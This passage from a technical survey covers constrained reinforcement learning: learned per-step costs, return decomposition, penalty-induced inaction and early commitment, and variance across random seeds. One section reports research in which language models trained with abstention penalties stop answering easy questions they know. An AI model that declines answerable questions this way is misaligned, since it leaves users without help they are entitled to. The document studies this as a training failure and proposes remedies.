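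Low and colleagues avoid copying the label. Their method, TraCeS, assumes that a violation cannot be undone, so the probability that an episode is still free of violations can only fall as it goes on. The method writes this probability as a product with one factor per step:

$$\Pr(\text{no violation}) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{\Pr(\text{no violation up to step } t)}{\Pr(\text{no violation up to step } t-1)}.$$

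A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, even if an earlier step had already made one likely. A factor near 0 means that the step added strong evidence of a violation. For a violating episode in the ten-step example, the correct factors are 0 at step 4 and 1 at every other step.

A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the episode so far, produces the factors. At each step, it outputs log p_t, which the design forces to be zero or negative. The sum of these logarithms gives the log of the predicted probability for the whole episode. Training adjusts the network to make the observed accept or reject labels more likely. Each label applies to a whole episode, but to predict a rejection, the network must lower the probability at one or more steps. Over many episodes, it fits the labels best by lowering the probability at steps that appear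 in rejected episodes but not in accepted ones.

The learner then treats −log p_t as the cost of step t. To have a fraction d of episodes accepted, it keeps the average total cost below −log d. The main experiments use d = 0.9, which gives a limit of 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, this limit is slightly stricter than necessary, so at least 90 per cent of episodes are acceptable if the predictions are right. The method therefore limits the rate of violations but does not impose a hard constraint. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's running summary, which replaces the violation flag, so no one has to define one.

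The experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks with eight seeds each. A hidden limit of 25 on the total cost determined the labels. The table gives the number of tasks on which the average cost stayed within that limit.

| Method | What it knows | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | the true cost and the limit | 7 of 12 |
| Chirra and colleagues | labels and the limit | 7 of 8 |
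| Low and colleagues | labels only | 12 of 12 |
| Simple model of cost and limit | labels only | 5 of 12 |

The method with less information did better than PPO with the true cost, partly because the cost of PPO with a multiplier tends to hover around the limit. The choice between the two label-based methods from the literature is less clear. TraCeS earned more reward on six of the eight shared tasks, but on a simulated two-legged walker, the method of Chirra and colleagues earned a reward of 2,798 at a cost of 0.3, while TraCeS earned 2,211 at a cost of 24.1.

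The labels in these runs also recorded more than one verdict per episode. They showed whether a violation had happened by each checkpoint, every 20 steps on most tasks and every 5 on the shorter ones. Low and colleagues tested single labels at the end of each episode on four tasks, with 5,000 labelled episodes. The agent stayed within the cost limit on two tasks, slightly exceeded it on a third with a cost of 26.6, and reached 50.8, twice the limit, on a simulated running robot. A few checkpoints per episode are therefore well worth the extra labelling.

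Wrong labels did moderate damage on most tasks. With 1,000 labelled episodes and 10 per cent of labels flipped, three of four tasks stayed within the limit, though reward fell by about a quarter on one of them. The exception was a one-legged hopper, whose cost rose from 18 to 34 with 5 per cent of labels wrong and to 49 with 20 per cent wrong. In a small trial with a human annotator and 100 labelled episodes per seed, the trained robot stayed upright in 67 per cent of test episodes, compared with 50 per cent for a robot trained with the method of Chirra and colleagues. Each percentage is based on 30 episodes.

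### Dividing up a return

If an episode ends with a numerical return instead of a verdict, *return decomposition* can spread that return over the steps. The best-known method is RUDDER, from 2019. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a recurrent network learns to predict the final return from every partial episode, and each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. The changes add up to the predicted return of the whole episode, so if the final prediction is accurate, the method redistributes reward across the steps without changing the total.

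In the ten-step example with M = 10 and a charge at the end, the prediction starts at 0. A permitted shortcut raises it by 0.5, a detour lowers it by 0.5, and the forbidden shortcut lowers it by 4.5. These changes equal the one-step advantages from the start of this section, and the network's memory again replaces the flag. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes the ideal result as an expected future reward that is always zero, because each step has already received as reward the full change it made to the expected return. The paper applies the idea to segments of a language model's reasoning. Estimating the value after each segment by sampling would be too slow during training or would require fewer, longer segments.

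Randomised return decomposition (2022) instead learns a reward for each state and action so that an episode's rewards add up to its return. To save computation in long episodes, it estimates the sum from a random sample of steps. Its weakness is that it assumes the steps contribute independently. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises this assumption for missing interactions between actions, and proposes a model in which steps depend on each other.

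A fixed reward per shortcut cannot express the seven-shortcut rule, which gives a penalty of 10 for the eighth shortcut. Under the initial policy, each shortcut has a 7 per cent chance of tipping the episode over the limit, so the best additive fit gives each one a penalty of 0.7. A shortcut also earns a reward of 1, which leaves a net reward of 0.3, so the best policy under the fitted reward takes all ten shortcuts and breaks the rule in every episode. Adding the running count of shortcuts to the state also fixes this problem.

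Low and colleagues say their method differs from return decomposition because it starts from yes-or-no labels and uses the result as a constraint instead of a reward. They also warn that the method does not recover the true costs behind the labels, only substitutes that are useful for control.

### When learned blame misleads

All these estimators learn which steps accompany violations, which may not be the steps that cause them. Suppose the learner in the ten-step example always takes the shortcuts at steps 3 and 4 either together or not at all. With one label per episode, blaming step 3 fits the data as well as blaming step 4. If the estimator picks step 3, training suppresses a harmless shortcut and leaves the forbidden one in place. Correcting this from episode labels requires retraining the estimator on episodes where the learner takes one shortcut without the other. A label after step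 3 would show immediately whether that step caused the violation, which is another reason to use checkpoints. Continued exploration also helps, because the estimator can't distinguish the effects of individual actions if the policy always repeats the same sequence.

Limits on a total produce a different distortion. The label changes at the step that crosses the limit, and the costs that Low and colleagues learned peak around that step. But the crossing step may have contributed no more than the steps before it, just as the eighth shortcut is no worse than the first. The peak therefore shows when the violation happened, although Low and colleagues present it as a sign of accurate credit. Assigning blame to the earlier steps that used up the budget requires a critic.

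An action can also be penalized for a chance event. If a random fault at step 7 breaks the rule in one episode out of five, whatever the learner does, the prediction drops at that step and the action taken there gets the penalty. Over many episodes the shortcut and the detour at that step receive equal blame, so this adds noise but not bias, though the blame in any single episode is wrong. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues that credit should instead reflect an action's causal effect on the return. Its test case compares a success through skill with a success through luck, where the last action changed nothing and so deserves no credit. Only the causal method, of those compared, distinguished the two.

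If the simulator can return to an earlier state, researchers can test the estimator directly by restarting a few violating episodes just before the step with the most blame and trying a different action there many times. If the violation rate does not fall, the blamed action accompanies the violation but does not cause it. Restarts take too much computation to use at every update, but a few dozen episodes are enough to reveal an estimator that consistently blames the wrong steps.

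## How penalties trap learning in poor solutions

Even when a penalty is large enough and falls on the right action, training can produce a policy that breaks no rule but is of little use. The learner may avoid penalties by no longer attempting the task, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. It may also settle on the first way it finds of obeying the rule, even if much better ones exist (*early commitment*).

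### Why giving up can look like progress

Take a task that needs four correct moves in a row. An untrained learner guesses each move correctly with probability 1/2, so it succeeds in one attempt out of 16. Success pays 10, any error costs M, and not trying pays 0. At a success rate of p, an attempt is worth

$$10p - M(1-p).$$

At p = 1/16, this is negative once M exceeds 2/3. Trying is worthwhile only when the success rate exceeds M/(M + 10). For every M, the best policy is to try and to make all four moves correctly, but a beginner can't reach that policy when M is large.

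The learner could still improve before it gives up, depending on which happens faster. Suppose it has one parameter for whether to try and one for each move, all starting at 0, so that it tries half the time. At M = 10, the gradient is −2.2 for trying and +0.3 for each correct move. The learner gives up seven times as fast as it improves, and it gets less practice as it tries less often. The last column of the table shows how far the probability of trying falls if the learner follows the exact gradient in very small steps.

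| M | Value of an attempt at the start | Success rate needed | Accuracy needed per move | Lowest probability of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 5% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | −0.3 | 9% | 55% | 49% |
| 10 | −8.8 | 50% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 100 | −93 | 91% | 98% | 0.000000005% |

With exact gradients, the learner always recovers, because even rare attempts improve the moves a little, until trying becomes worthwhile again. A learner that estimates gradients from sampled episodes can make this improvement only when a sample includes an attempt. At the low point for M = 10, about one in 28 batches of 32 episodes contains an attempt. For M = 100, the learner would make one attempt in about 20 billion episodes, so in practice it stops learning.

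The usual training curves look healthy throughout. At M = 10, the mean return climbs from −4.4 to 0 and stays there, while the share of episodes with a violation drops from 47 per cent to almost nothing. Only the number of attempts reveals the problem, so it helps to log that number separately and to compare the return with that of a policy that does nothing.

### The resource-harvesting experiment

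Huang and Ontañón (2020) gave the best-known demonstration in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They used PPO to train a learner to harvest resources in µRTS, a small strategy game. The learner gets a reward of 1 when a worker picks up a resource and another 1 when the worker returns it to base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the learner chooses a unit, a type of action and details such as the direction, and many combinations are invalid.

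Huang and Ontañón compared action masking with penalizing each invalid action. They tested four penalty values and four map sizes, with four seeds each. They counted the task as solved at a return of 40. The table gives the mean return at the end of training.

| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
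| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

On the smallest map, learners with a penalty of −1 stopped selecting invalid units, but they also stopped harvesting. They had earned their first reward after 0.53 per cent of training, almost as early as learners with the successful penalty of −0.01 (0.51 per cent). A harvest order needs the right direction as well as a valid unit, and at −1 a single wrong guess cancels the reward for picking up a resource.

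The larger maps are weaker evidence against penalties, because learners with no penalty failed there too. On the 24 × 24 map, a random choice selects a usable unit only 2 times in 576. Without a penalty, the learners selected an invalid unit at 198 of 200 steps at the end of training. With a penalty of −0.1, they stopped selecting invalid units but got no more reward. The results on the larger maps therefore mainly show that a penalty does not solve a hard exploration problem, and the evidence that a penalty can cause inaction comes from the smallest map.

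Huang and Ontañón tested the mask in two further conditions. In the first, the software drew only valid actions but computed the update as if there were no mask. Returns were 59.6, 40, 40 and 38.5 from the smallest map to the largest, but the policy changed far more abruptly between updates, and solving the largest map took 49 per cent of training instead of 18. In the second, they trained with the mask and removed it for testing. Returns dropped to 33.5, 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4, but on the three larger maps they were still far higher than any penalised learner's.

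*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the comparison by examining actions that are rarely valid but essential, such as descending a staircase in the dungeon game Craftax. Away from staircases the action achieves nothing, so the update lowers its probability there. Because the network shares parameters between states, the probability also falls at staircases the learner has not reached yet. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million. An explicit penalty would probably speed this up, since the rate of suppression in the paper's theorem grows with the disadvantage of the invalid action.

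The learners did recover, though, and on these games the lack of a mask mostly delayed learning. The strongest network reached a final return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, over four seeds. It needed 84 per cent of training to reach a return of 1 without the mask, compared with 63 per cent with it.

Masking can also make learning worse. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) reports this result for every reinforcement-learning algorithm tried on a design-software task. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that the learner lost useful negative feedback and explored too little.

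### Language models that stop answering

To discourage made-up answers, some developers train language models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. This is the four-move task with different numbers, and answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can end up declining questions it would almost certainly get right.

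Their main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything loses points on average. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, in all three seeds. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time when forced to respond. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, so wrong answers to hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

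The tendency not to answer spreads between questions through shared parameters. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer nearly the right set of questions.

Developers often add a term that pulls the policy back towards the original model, usually based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This term does not necessarily prevent the collapse, because if the model answers with probability g, the gradients of both the reward and the term contain the factor g(1 − g), which goes to zero as the model stops answering. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient measured 0, compared with 108 in the control. The mean reward still rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t after t updates, so the reward curve again looks like steady improvement.

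In one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed by update 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates and then recovered. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because the model still declined many easy questions. The smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 updates. All these runs used one family of models, short factual questions and a fixed first token for answering or declining. Models that refuse in free text may behave differently.

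GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the success rate needed to escape the trap. When attempts are so rare that a group of 16 contains at most one, that attempt has an advantage of +3.9 if it succeeds and −3.9 if it fails, whatever the size of the reward or the penalty. Trying then becomes more likely only if the success rate exceeds 50 per cent. In the four-move task, this lowers the threshold from 91 to 50 per cent for M = 100, but raises it from 9 to 50 per cent for M = 1. A designer who chose a mild penalty to avoid inaction therefore loses that protection once attempts become rare.

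### Settling on the first feasible solution

Early commitment starts when most episodes break the rule. The mean return is then very low, so any feasible episode scores far above it. Under GRPO, a lone feasible episode in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9 if the other 15 have equal returns, however well it performs the task. The update reinforces every action in that episode, including the poor ones.

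Suppose an episode can end in a violation with a return of −100, a mediocre feasible result worth 2 or a good one worth 9, and the learner currently reaches these with probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. If each result has its own parameter, the gradient for that parameter is the probability of the result times its advantage. The mean return is −89.7, so the gradients are 0.08 × 91.7 = 7.3 for the mediocre result and 0.02 × 98.7 = 2.0 for the good one. The mediocre result's gradient is almost four times as large because the two advantages are similar and the mediocre result is four times as common. With a return of −1 for a violation, the two gradients would be nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. A larger penalty therefore makes learning favour the feasible solution found most often, with less regard to how good it is.

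Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, examined how a low baseline makes a learner commit to an action. In their simplest test, the learner chooses between two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the advantages are 2 and 1, both positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it has just taken. In 100 runs of 200 updates at each of three step sizes, the share of runs that ended on the worse action grew with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

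These figures are for the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. In this test, the rescaling divides the advantage by the probability of the action taken. Each time the learner repeats the worse action, the parameter therefore moves by at least a fixed amount, and the policy can become certain so quickly that the learner never tries the better action again. The ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps as the policy becomes certain. Chung and colleagues prove that it converges to the better action here, although in their experiments it could stay near the worse one for a long time. PPO and GRPO start from the ordinary gradient, so the percentages do not apply directly to them.

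A second test is closer to the situation of a learner whose early choices are mostly violations. Three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy chose them with probabilities of 0.6, 12 and 88 per cent. Some runs settled permanently on the action with reward 0.7, even with the baseline that minimises the noise in the gradient. None of the 15 runs settled there when the baseline was the policy's current expected return. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that this baseline, with a suitable learning rate, makes the natural policy gradient converge to the best policy with probability 1.

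A low baseline is therefore less dangerous if it is accurate. A critic that lags behind the policy is a greater risk. If the learner has just stopped breaking the rule but the critic still predicts returns of about −90, every feasible action has a large positive advantage, as in the test with a baseline of −1.

Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid of four rooms, with nearby goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. They computed action values exactly, so noise in the returns did not affect the results. Over 50 runs, lower baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner and left it stuck on worse solutions. With the lowest baseline, the policy eventually reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned better returns but did not fully converge.

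Training logs can help to tell the two traps apart:

| Logged quantity | Inaction trap | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | levels off at the value of doing nothing | jumps, then levels off below a known feasible return |
| Violations | near zero | near zero |
| Attempts at the task | near zero | frequent |
| Variety of feasible solutions | none | shrinks soon after the jump |
| Final return in other seeds | usually the same | often different |

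### Are these true local optima?

In the simplest setting, the poor solutions that trap learning are not local optima, which are policies that no small change can improve. This matters because longer training with better gradient estimates would not help a policy escape a local optimum. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, describes a 2021 theorem by Agarwal and co-authors for policies with a separate parameter for every action in every state. Such a policy converges to the global optimum if the gradients are exact and the learning rate is small enough. The theorem also covers penalised tasks, because a penalty is part of the reward. The largest learning rate it allows is (1 − γ)³/8, which is about one ten-millionth at γ = 0.99.

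The apparent local optimum in this setting is a *plateau*, a region where the gradient is tiny but still points the right way. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that the error remaining after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but that the constants can be very large. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed tasks where the number of updates grows doubly exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. According to the survey, progress stalls when the best action has a probability near zero, as it does after a heavy penalty in the four-move task.

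Sampling makes plateaus harder to leave, although it need not make them permanent. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that when the learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions with different mean rewards, the ordinary policy gradient finds the best one with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. Its steps shrink as the policy nears certainty, so it never repeats a single action forever. But the proof assumes endless training, so it gives no practical assurance for a learner that makes one attempt in 20 billion episodes.

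Networks can create traps that remain even with exact gradients and unlimited time. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four actions, whose rewards are 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy has two parameters, and two fixed numbers describe each action. From one starting point, the learner settles on the action with reward 8, because the neighbouring regions have rewards of 7 and 6. The policy could represent the action with reward 9, but every path to it from there first lowers the expected reward. Swapping the numbers that describe the second- and third-best actions lets the learner reach the reward of 9 from any starting point.

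According to one analysis, the learner is safe from getting trapped in a poor solution if some weighting of the action features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. The weighting does not have to reproduce the rewards, even approximately. The ranking condition is hard to check in a large network, so a run that seems stuck could be on a slow plateau or at a dead end. Training for longer only helps if the run is on a plateau.

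### A global guarantee for one penalty method

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove that a penalty method can reach a near-optimal policy despite the non-convex landscape. Their learner's only objective is to maximise the entropy of its visits to states and actions, which means covering the environment as evenly as possible. A constraint limits how often it visits them. The penalty is β times the square of the violation, so it falls smoothly to zero as the violation does.

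The proof rests on the fact that the problem is convex when written in terms of visit frequencies instead of network parameters. It needs several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The policy's scores for actions, the objective and the constraint all vary smoothly.
- Near any policy, the parameters can be recovered from the visit frequencies, and small changes in those frequencies correspond to small changes in the parameters.
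- Strong duality holds, so that some finite multiplier on the constraint gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem.

The method needs a β on the order of 1/ε and about 1/ε⁶ episodes to get within ε of the best objective with an expected violation of at most ε. Ignoring constants, that is a million episodes for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01. Wolf and colleagues expect the true requirement to be lower.

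In their gridworld, raising β from 0.005 to 100 increased the time to convergence from 2,200 to 10,000 epochs. Once β was large enough for feasibility, further increases hardly changed the final result. The flat penalty in the four-move task did much more harm. One reason for the difference is that the gridworld penalty is quadratic. Another is that the gridworld objective rewards the learner for going everywhere, so it gains nothing from standing still. The guarantee also allows a small violation of an average limit, so it does not cover a flat penalty for breaking a hard constraint.

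### Avoiding the traps

The most direct remedy for inaction is a smaller penalty at the start. In the four-move task, trying has a higher expected return than doing nothing as long as M stays below 10p/(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. That limit is 0.67 for a beginner, 10 at a success rate of 50 per cent and 90 at 90 per cent. A designer can start at M = 0.5 and raise it as the learner improves, checking the number of attempts after each increase. Raising M to 100 at a success rate of 90 per cent would make doing nothing the better option again. A small penalty also weakens early commitment, as the example with three results showed. However, M may be below the penalty threshold for a while, so the learner may break the rule more often early on, though this usually does no harm in a simulator.

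An entropy bonus keeps a learner making some attempts, but a small one may do nothing. For a beginner in the four-move task with M = 10, a temperature of 1 on the choice of whether to try would hold attempts at only 0.02 per cent, while a temperature of 3 would hold them at 5 per cent. Huang and Ontañón's learners stopped making attempts despite an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. Che and colleagues show that the bonus's gradient vanishes along with the reward gradient as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, so adding the bonus after a collapse barely helps. Since the bonus also causes violations in the final policy, it should be strong early and fade later.

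Demonstrations raise the success rate before the penalty can teach the learner not to try. If imitation brings each of the four moves to 90 per cent accuracy, the learner succeeds in 66 per cent of attempts, and trying is better than not trying for any M up to 19. At M = 100 it would need 98 per cent accuracy per move, so demonstrations work better when combined with a gradual increase in M. Li and Shi's ablation supports including demonstrations. Without them and the credits for compliant actions, the penalty no longer reliably produced agents that both finished the task and obeyed the rules.

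Easier starting tasks have a similar effect. If training begins just before the last move, with the first three already made correctly, the learner succeeds half the time. Trying then has a higher expected return than not trying for any M below 10, whereas the limit was 0.67 when starting from the first move. Once the learner makes the last move correctly 95 per cent of the time, training can start one move earlier, and so on back to the beginning. When only the first move is left to learn, the limit on M is still 7.5. This method requires a simulator that can start an episode partway through.

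Training can also remove the option of doing nothing. Che and colleagues had their models answer every question during training and report their confidence, and rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence. A separate rule then decided after training which answers to withhold. Under this rule, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The equivalent in the four-move task is to require an attempt in every training episode and decide afterwards whether the success rate justifies using the policy. A physical robot would fall during compulsory attempts, so this approach belongs in simulation.

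To prevent early commitment, Chung and colleagues propose drawing training actions from a separate policy that gives every action some minimum probability, and reweighting the updates to correct for the difference between the two policies. They prove that this leads to the best action in one-step problems, even with a poor baseline. In longer tasks, the reweighting can make training unstable, and the extra exploration will sometimes lead to forbidden actions. A simpler check is whether several runs with different seeds settle on the same solution.

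## Judging results across random seeds

Two training runs with the same settings can end differently, one with a good feasible policy and the other in one of the two traps. The *random seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices, so comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance.

### Where the differences come from

The seed determines the network's initial weights, the actions the learner samples from its policy and whatever is random in the environment, such as starting positions or traffic. In PPO, it also determines how each batch is shuffled before the gradient steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that graphics processors and machine-learning software can behave differently from run to run even with a fixed seed.

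Small differences between seeds grow because the policy collects its own training data. In the four-move task with its penalty for failed attempts, an untrained learner tries half the time and succeeds in one episode out of 32. Its first batch of 32 episodes contains no success 36 per cent of the time, and three or more successes 8 per cent of the time. Three successes give the learner something to reinforce, but a learner with none is already heading for the inaction trap. Luck also determines which feasible solution a learner finds first, much as it determined which action the bandit runs of Chung and colleagues settled on.

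Outcomes therefore tend to split into groups. Suppose eight of ten runs on the ten-step example find the best feasible policy, with a return of 9, and two take only detours, with a return of 0. The mean is 7.2 and the standard deviation is 3.8. No run scored near 7.2, and one standard deviation above the mean is 11, which is higher than any feasible policy can achieve.

Including the penalty in the reported return makes this worse. If the two failed runs take all ten shortcuts instead, the mean return is −10.8 at M = 100 and −190.8 at M = 1,000, although the ten policies behave identically in both cases. Comparing runs with different penalties requires separate measures of task return and violation rate.

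O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, found this kind of split in a PPO learner that solves equations step by step. In his larger experiment, six of eight runs learned the task and two got stuck. He reports that share and the mean with and without the stuck runs, which is far more informative than an overall mean alone. With only eight runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of successful runs is wide, from 35 to 97 per cent.

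A small spread across seeds can also mean that all the runs did badly. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues tried to make training steadier by accepting an update only if the new policy scored at least as well as the old one in a short test. For PPO on a two-legged walking task, this raised the mean return from −52 to −3 and cut the standard deviation from 109 to 66. For trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, it cut the standard deviation from 57 to 11, but the mean return fell from 105 to −35. The short test also offers little protection against rare violations, because it used only five to ten episodes. If 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation, a test of ten episodes will include none about 90 per cent of the time.

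### How much results vary

The best-known warning about seeds comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). Henderson, Islam and colleagues used TRPO to train a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

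Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how much a published score could vary by chance. They needed 50 to 100 runs to get a reliable figure for the usual summary, the median score across games. They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs, but it is a poor choice for a hard constraint. If 20 per cent of the runs on a task fail, all the failures fall in the worst quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. They also suggest plotting the share of runs above each score, which keeps the failures visible.

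Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent measurement of how results vary across seeds in constrained reinforcement learning. They used *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks with limits on average cost, and trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side. It shrank to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest, where the learner sometimes fails to find a useful policy. A narrow interval from three seeds can be due to chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

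*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained simulated drivers using PPO and a multiplier, with and without extra signals from a model that interprets images. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget. On the hardest of three levels, with ten seeds per method, the catastrophe rate had a standard deviation across seeds of 12.2 percentage points for the plain method and 8.9 with the extra signals. Testing each policy on 50 episodes can produce a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so chance in testing explains at most about a third of the plain method's variance, and the rest reflects real differences between the trained policies.

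The extra signals lowered the catastrophe rate on nine of the ten matched seeds at that level. If they made no difference, they would do better on nine or more seeds only about 1 per cent of the time. At the easiest level, the plain method did better on all three seeds, but this would happen one time in eight if the methods were equally good, so that reversal could easily be chance.

### Seed variance in language models

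Some language-model training is very repeatable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting, and the standard deviation of the success rate was at most half a percentage point for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found a margin of about ±0.02 in the performance level that three runs were approaching. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs rewarded only for the outcome solved 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 per cent of familiar machine-learning tasks, but they started from the same fine-tuned model and differed only in task order and sampled actions. Starting from a model that already succeeds fairly often probably also makes results more repeatable, because it avoids a long wait for the first success.

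The results of other training can depend heavily on the random seed. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct specific mistakes on imitation websites, using a mixture of GRPO and imitation of a stronger model. In one task, the agent had to click a filter button that it wrongly believed was already on. In about 40 per cent of runs, the trained agent clicked it roughly 9 per cent of the time, and in the rest it did so roughly 80 per cent of the time. An earlier draft had reported no correct clicks in 14 tests and concluded that training could not fix this mistake. They withdrew that conclusion after five new seeds gave success rates of 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent. The evidence that runs fall into exactly two groups is weaker than the evidence that they vary widely, because their statistical test gave p = 0.07 with ten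 seeds.

They also estimated that, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, as in this task, a comparison of two single runs would show a real improvement of 7.7 percentage points as a decline 33 to 44 per cent of the time.

Testing one trained model more thoroughly does not show whether a result holds across seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning after training with a reward for accuracy. Three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each result was statistically significant by that run's own controls. Each result is correct for its own model, but the three cannot establish the reward's effect because the sign changes with the seed.

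The same gap appears in supervised training, where a model imitates examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling variation that error bars normally show. The project had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from this noise.

As a control, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with random rewards. Such rewards make every policy equally good, so the true policy gradient is zero. GRPO nevertheless improved the model's performance with one seed and worsened it with another, while two methods that follow the policy gradient more closely left performance roughly unchanged. A similar control for a constraint is to apply the penalty at random, at the same overall rate as the real one. If violations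 fall as much under the random penalty, the improvement cannot be attributed to the real penalty.

### Finding which source matters

The first step is to give the learner and the environment separate seeds, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends. If they share one global seed, a larger network uses up more random numbers before the first episode. Two networks of different sizes then get different starting states from the same seed, although the experimenter meant to compare them under equal conditions.

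To test whether initial weights matter, one can create five initial networks and train each four times, randomizing everything else. If four of the 20 runs fail and the weights have no influence, the chance that all four failures come from the same network is only 0.1 per cent. That pattern would therefore be strong evidence that the network's initial weights contributed to the failures. Failures scattered over several networks would suggest another cause. The same design works for the environment's seed or the order of the training data.

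Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, used pairs of runs instead of groups of four. Their learners controlled simulated robots from camera images, and on a walking task a few of the 40 runs failed early and never recovered. To test whether bad initial weights caused this, they trained ten pairs of runs per task. The runs in each pair shared only their initial weights and first experiences. Across five tasks, the scores within pairs were almost uncorrelated, so sharing a starting point did not lead runs to similar scores.

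The actual cause was that the networks' outputs grew so large that every action sat at its limit, where the gradient nearly vanishes. Scaling the input vector of the network's last layer to a fixed length, together with other fixes, cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by more than two thirds. The learner was not PPO or GRPO, but a failed run with those methods may also have a fixable fault, and running more seeds would only measure how often that fault occurs.

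Repeating runs that share a source of randomness can show how much that source contributes to the variation in results. Fixing every source but one does not, because each source can produce nearly all the variation alone. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, over 4,000 runs of an image classifier, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 per cent, compared with 0.160 when everything varied. Training is so sensitive that any small change, even to a single weight, makes it follow a different path.

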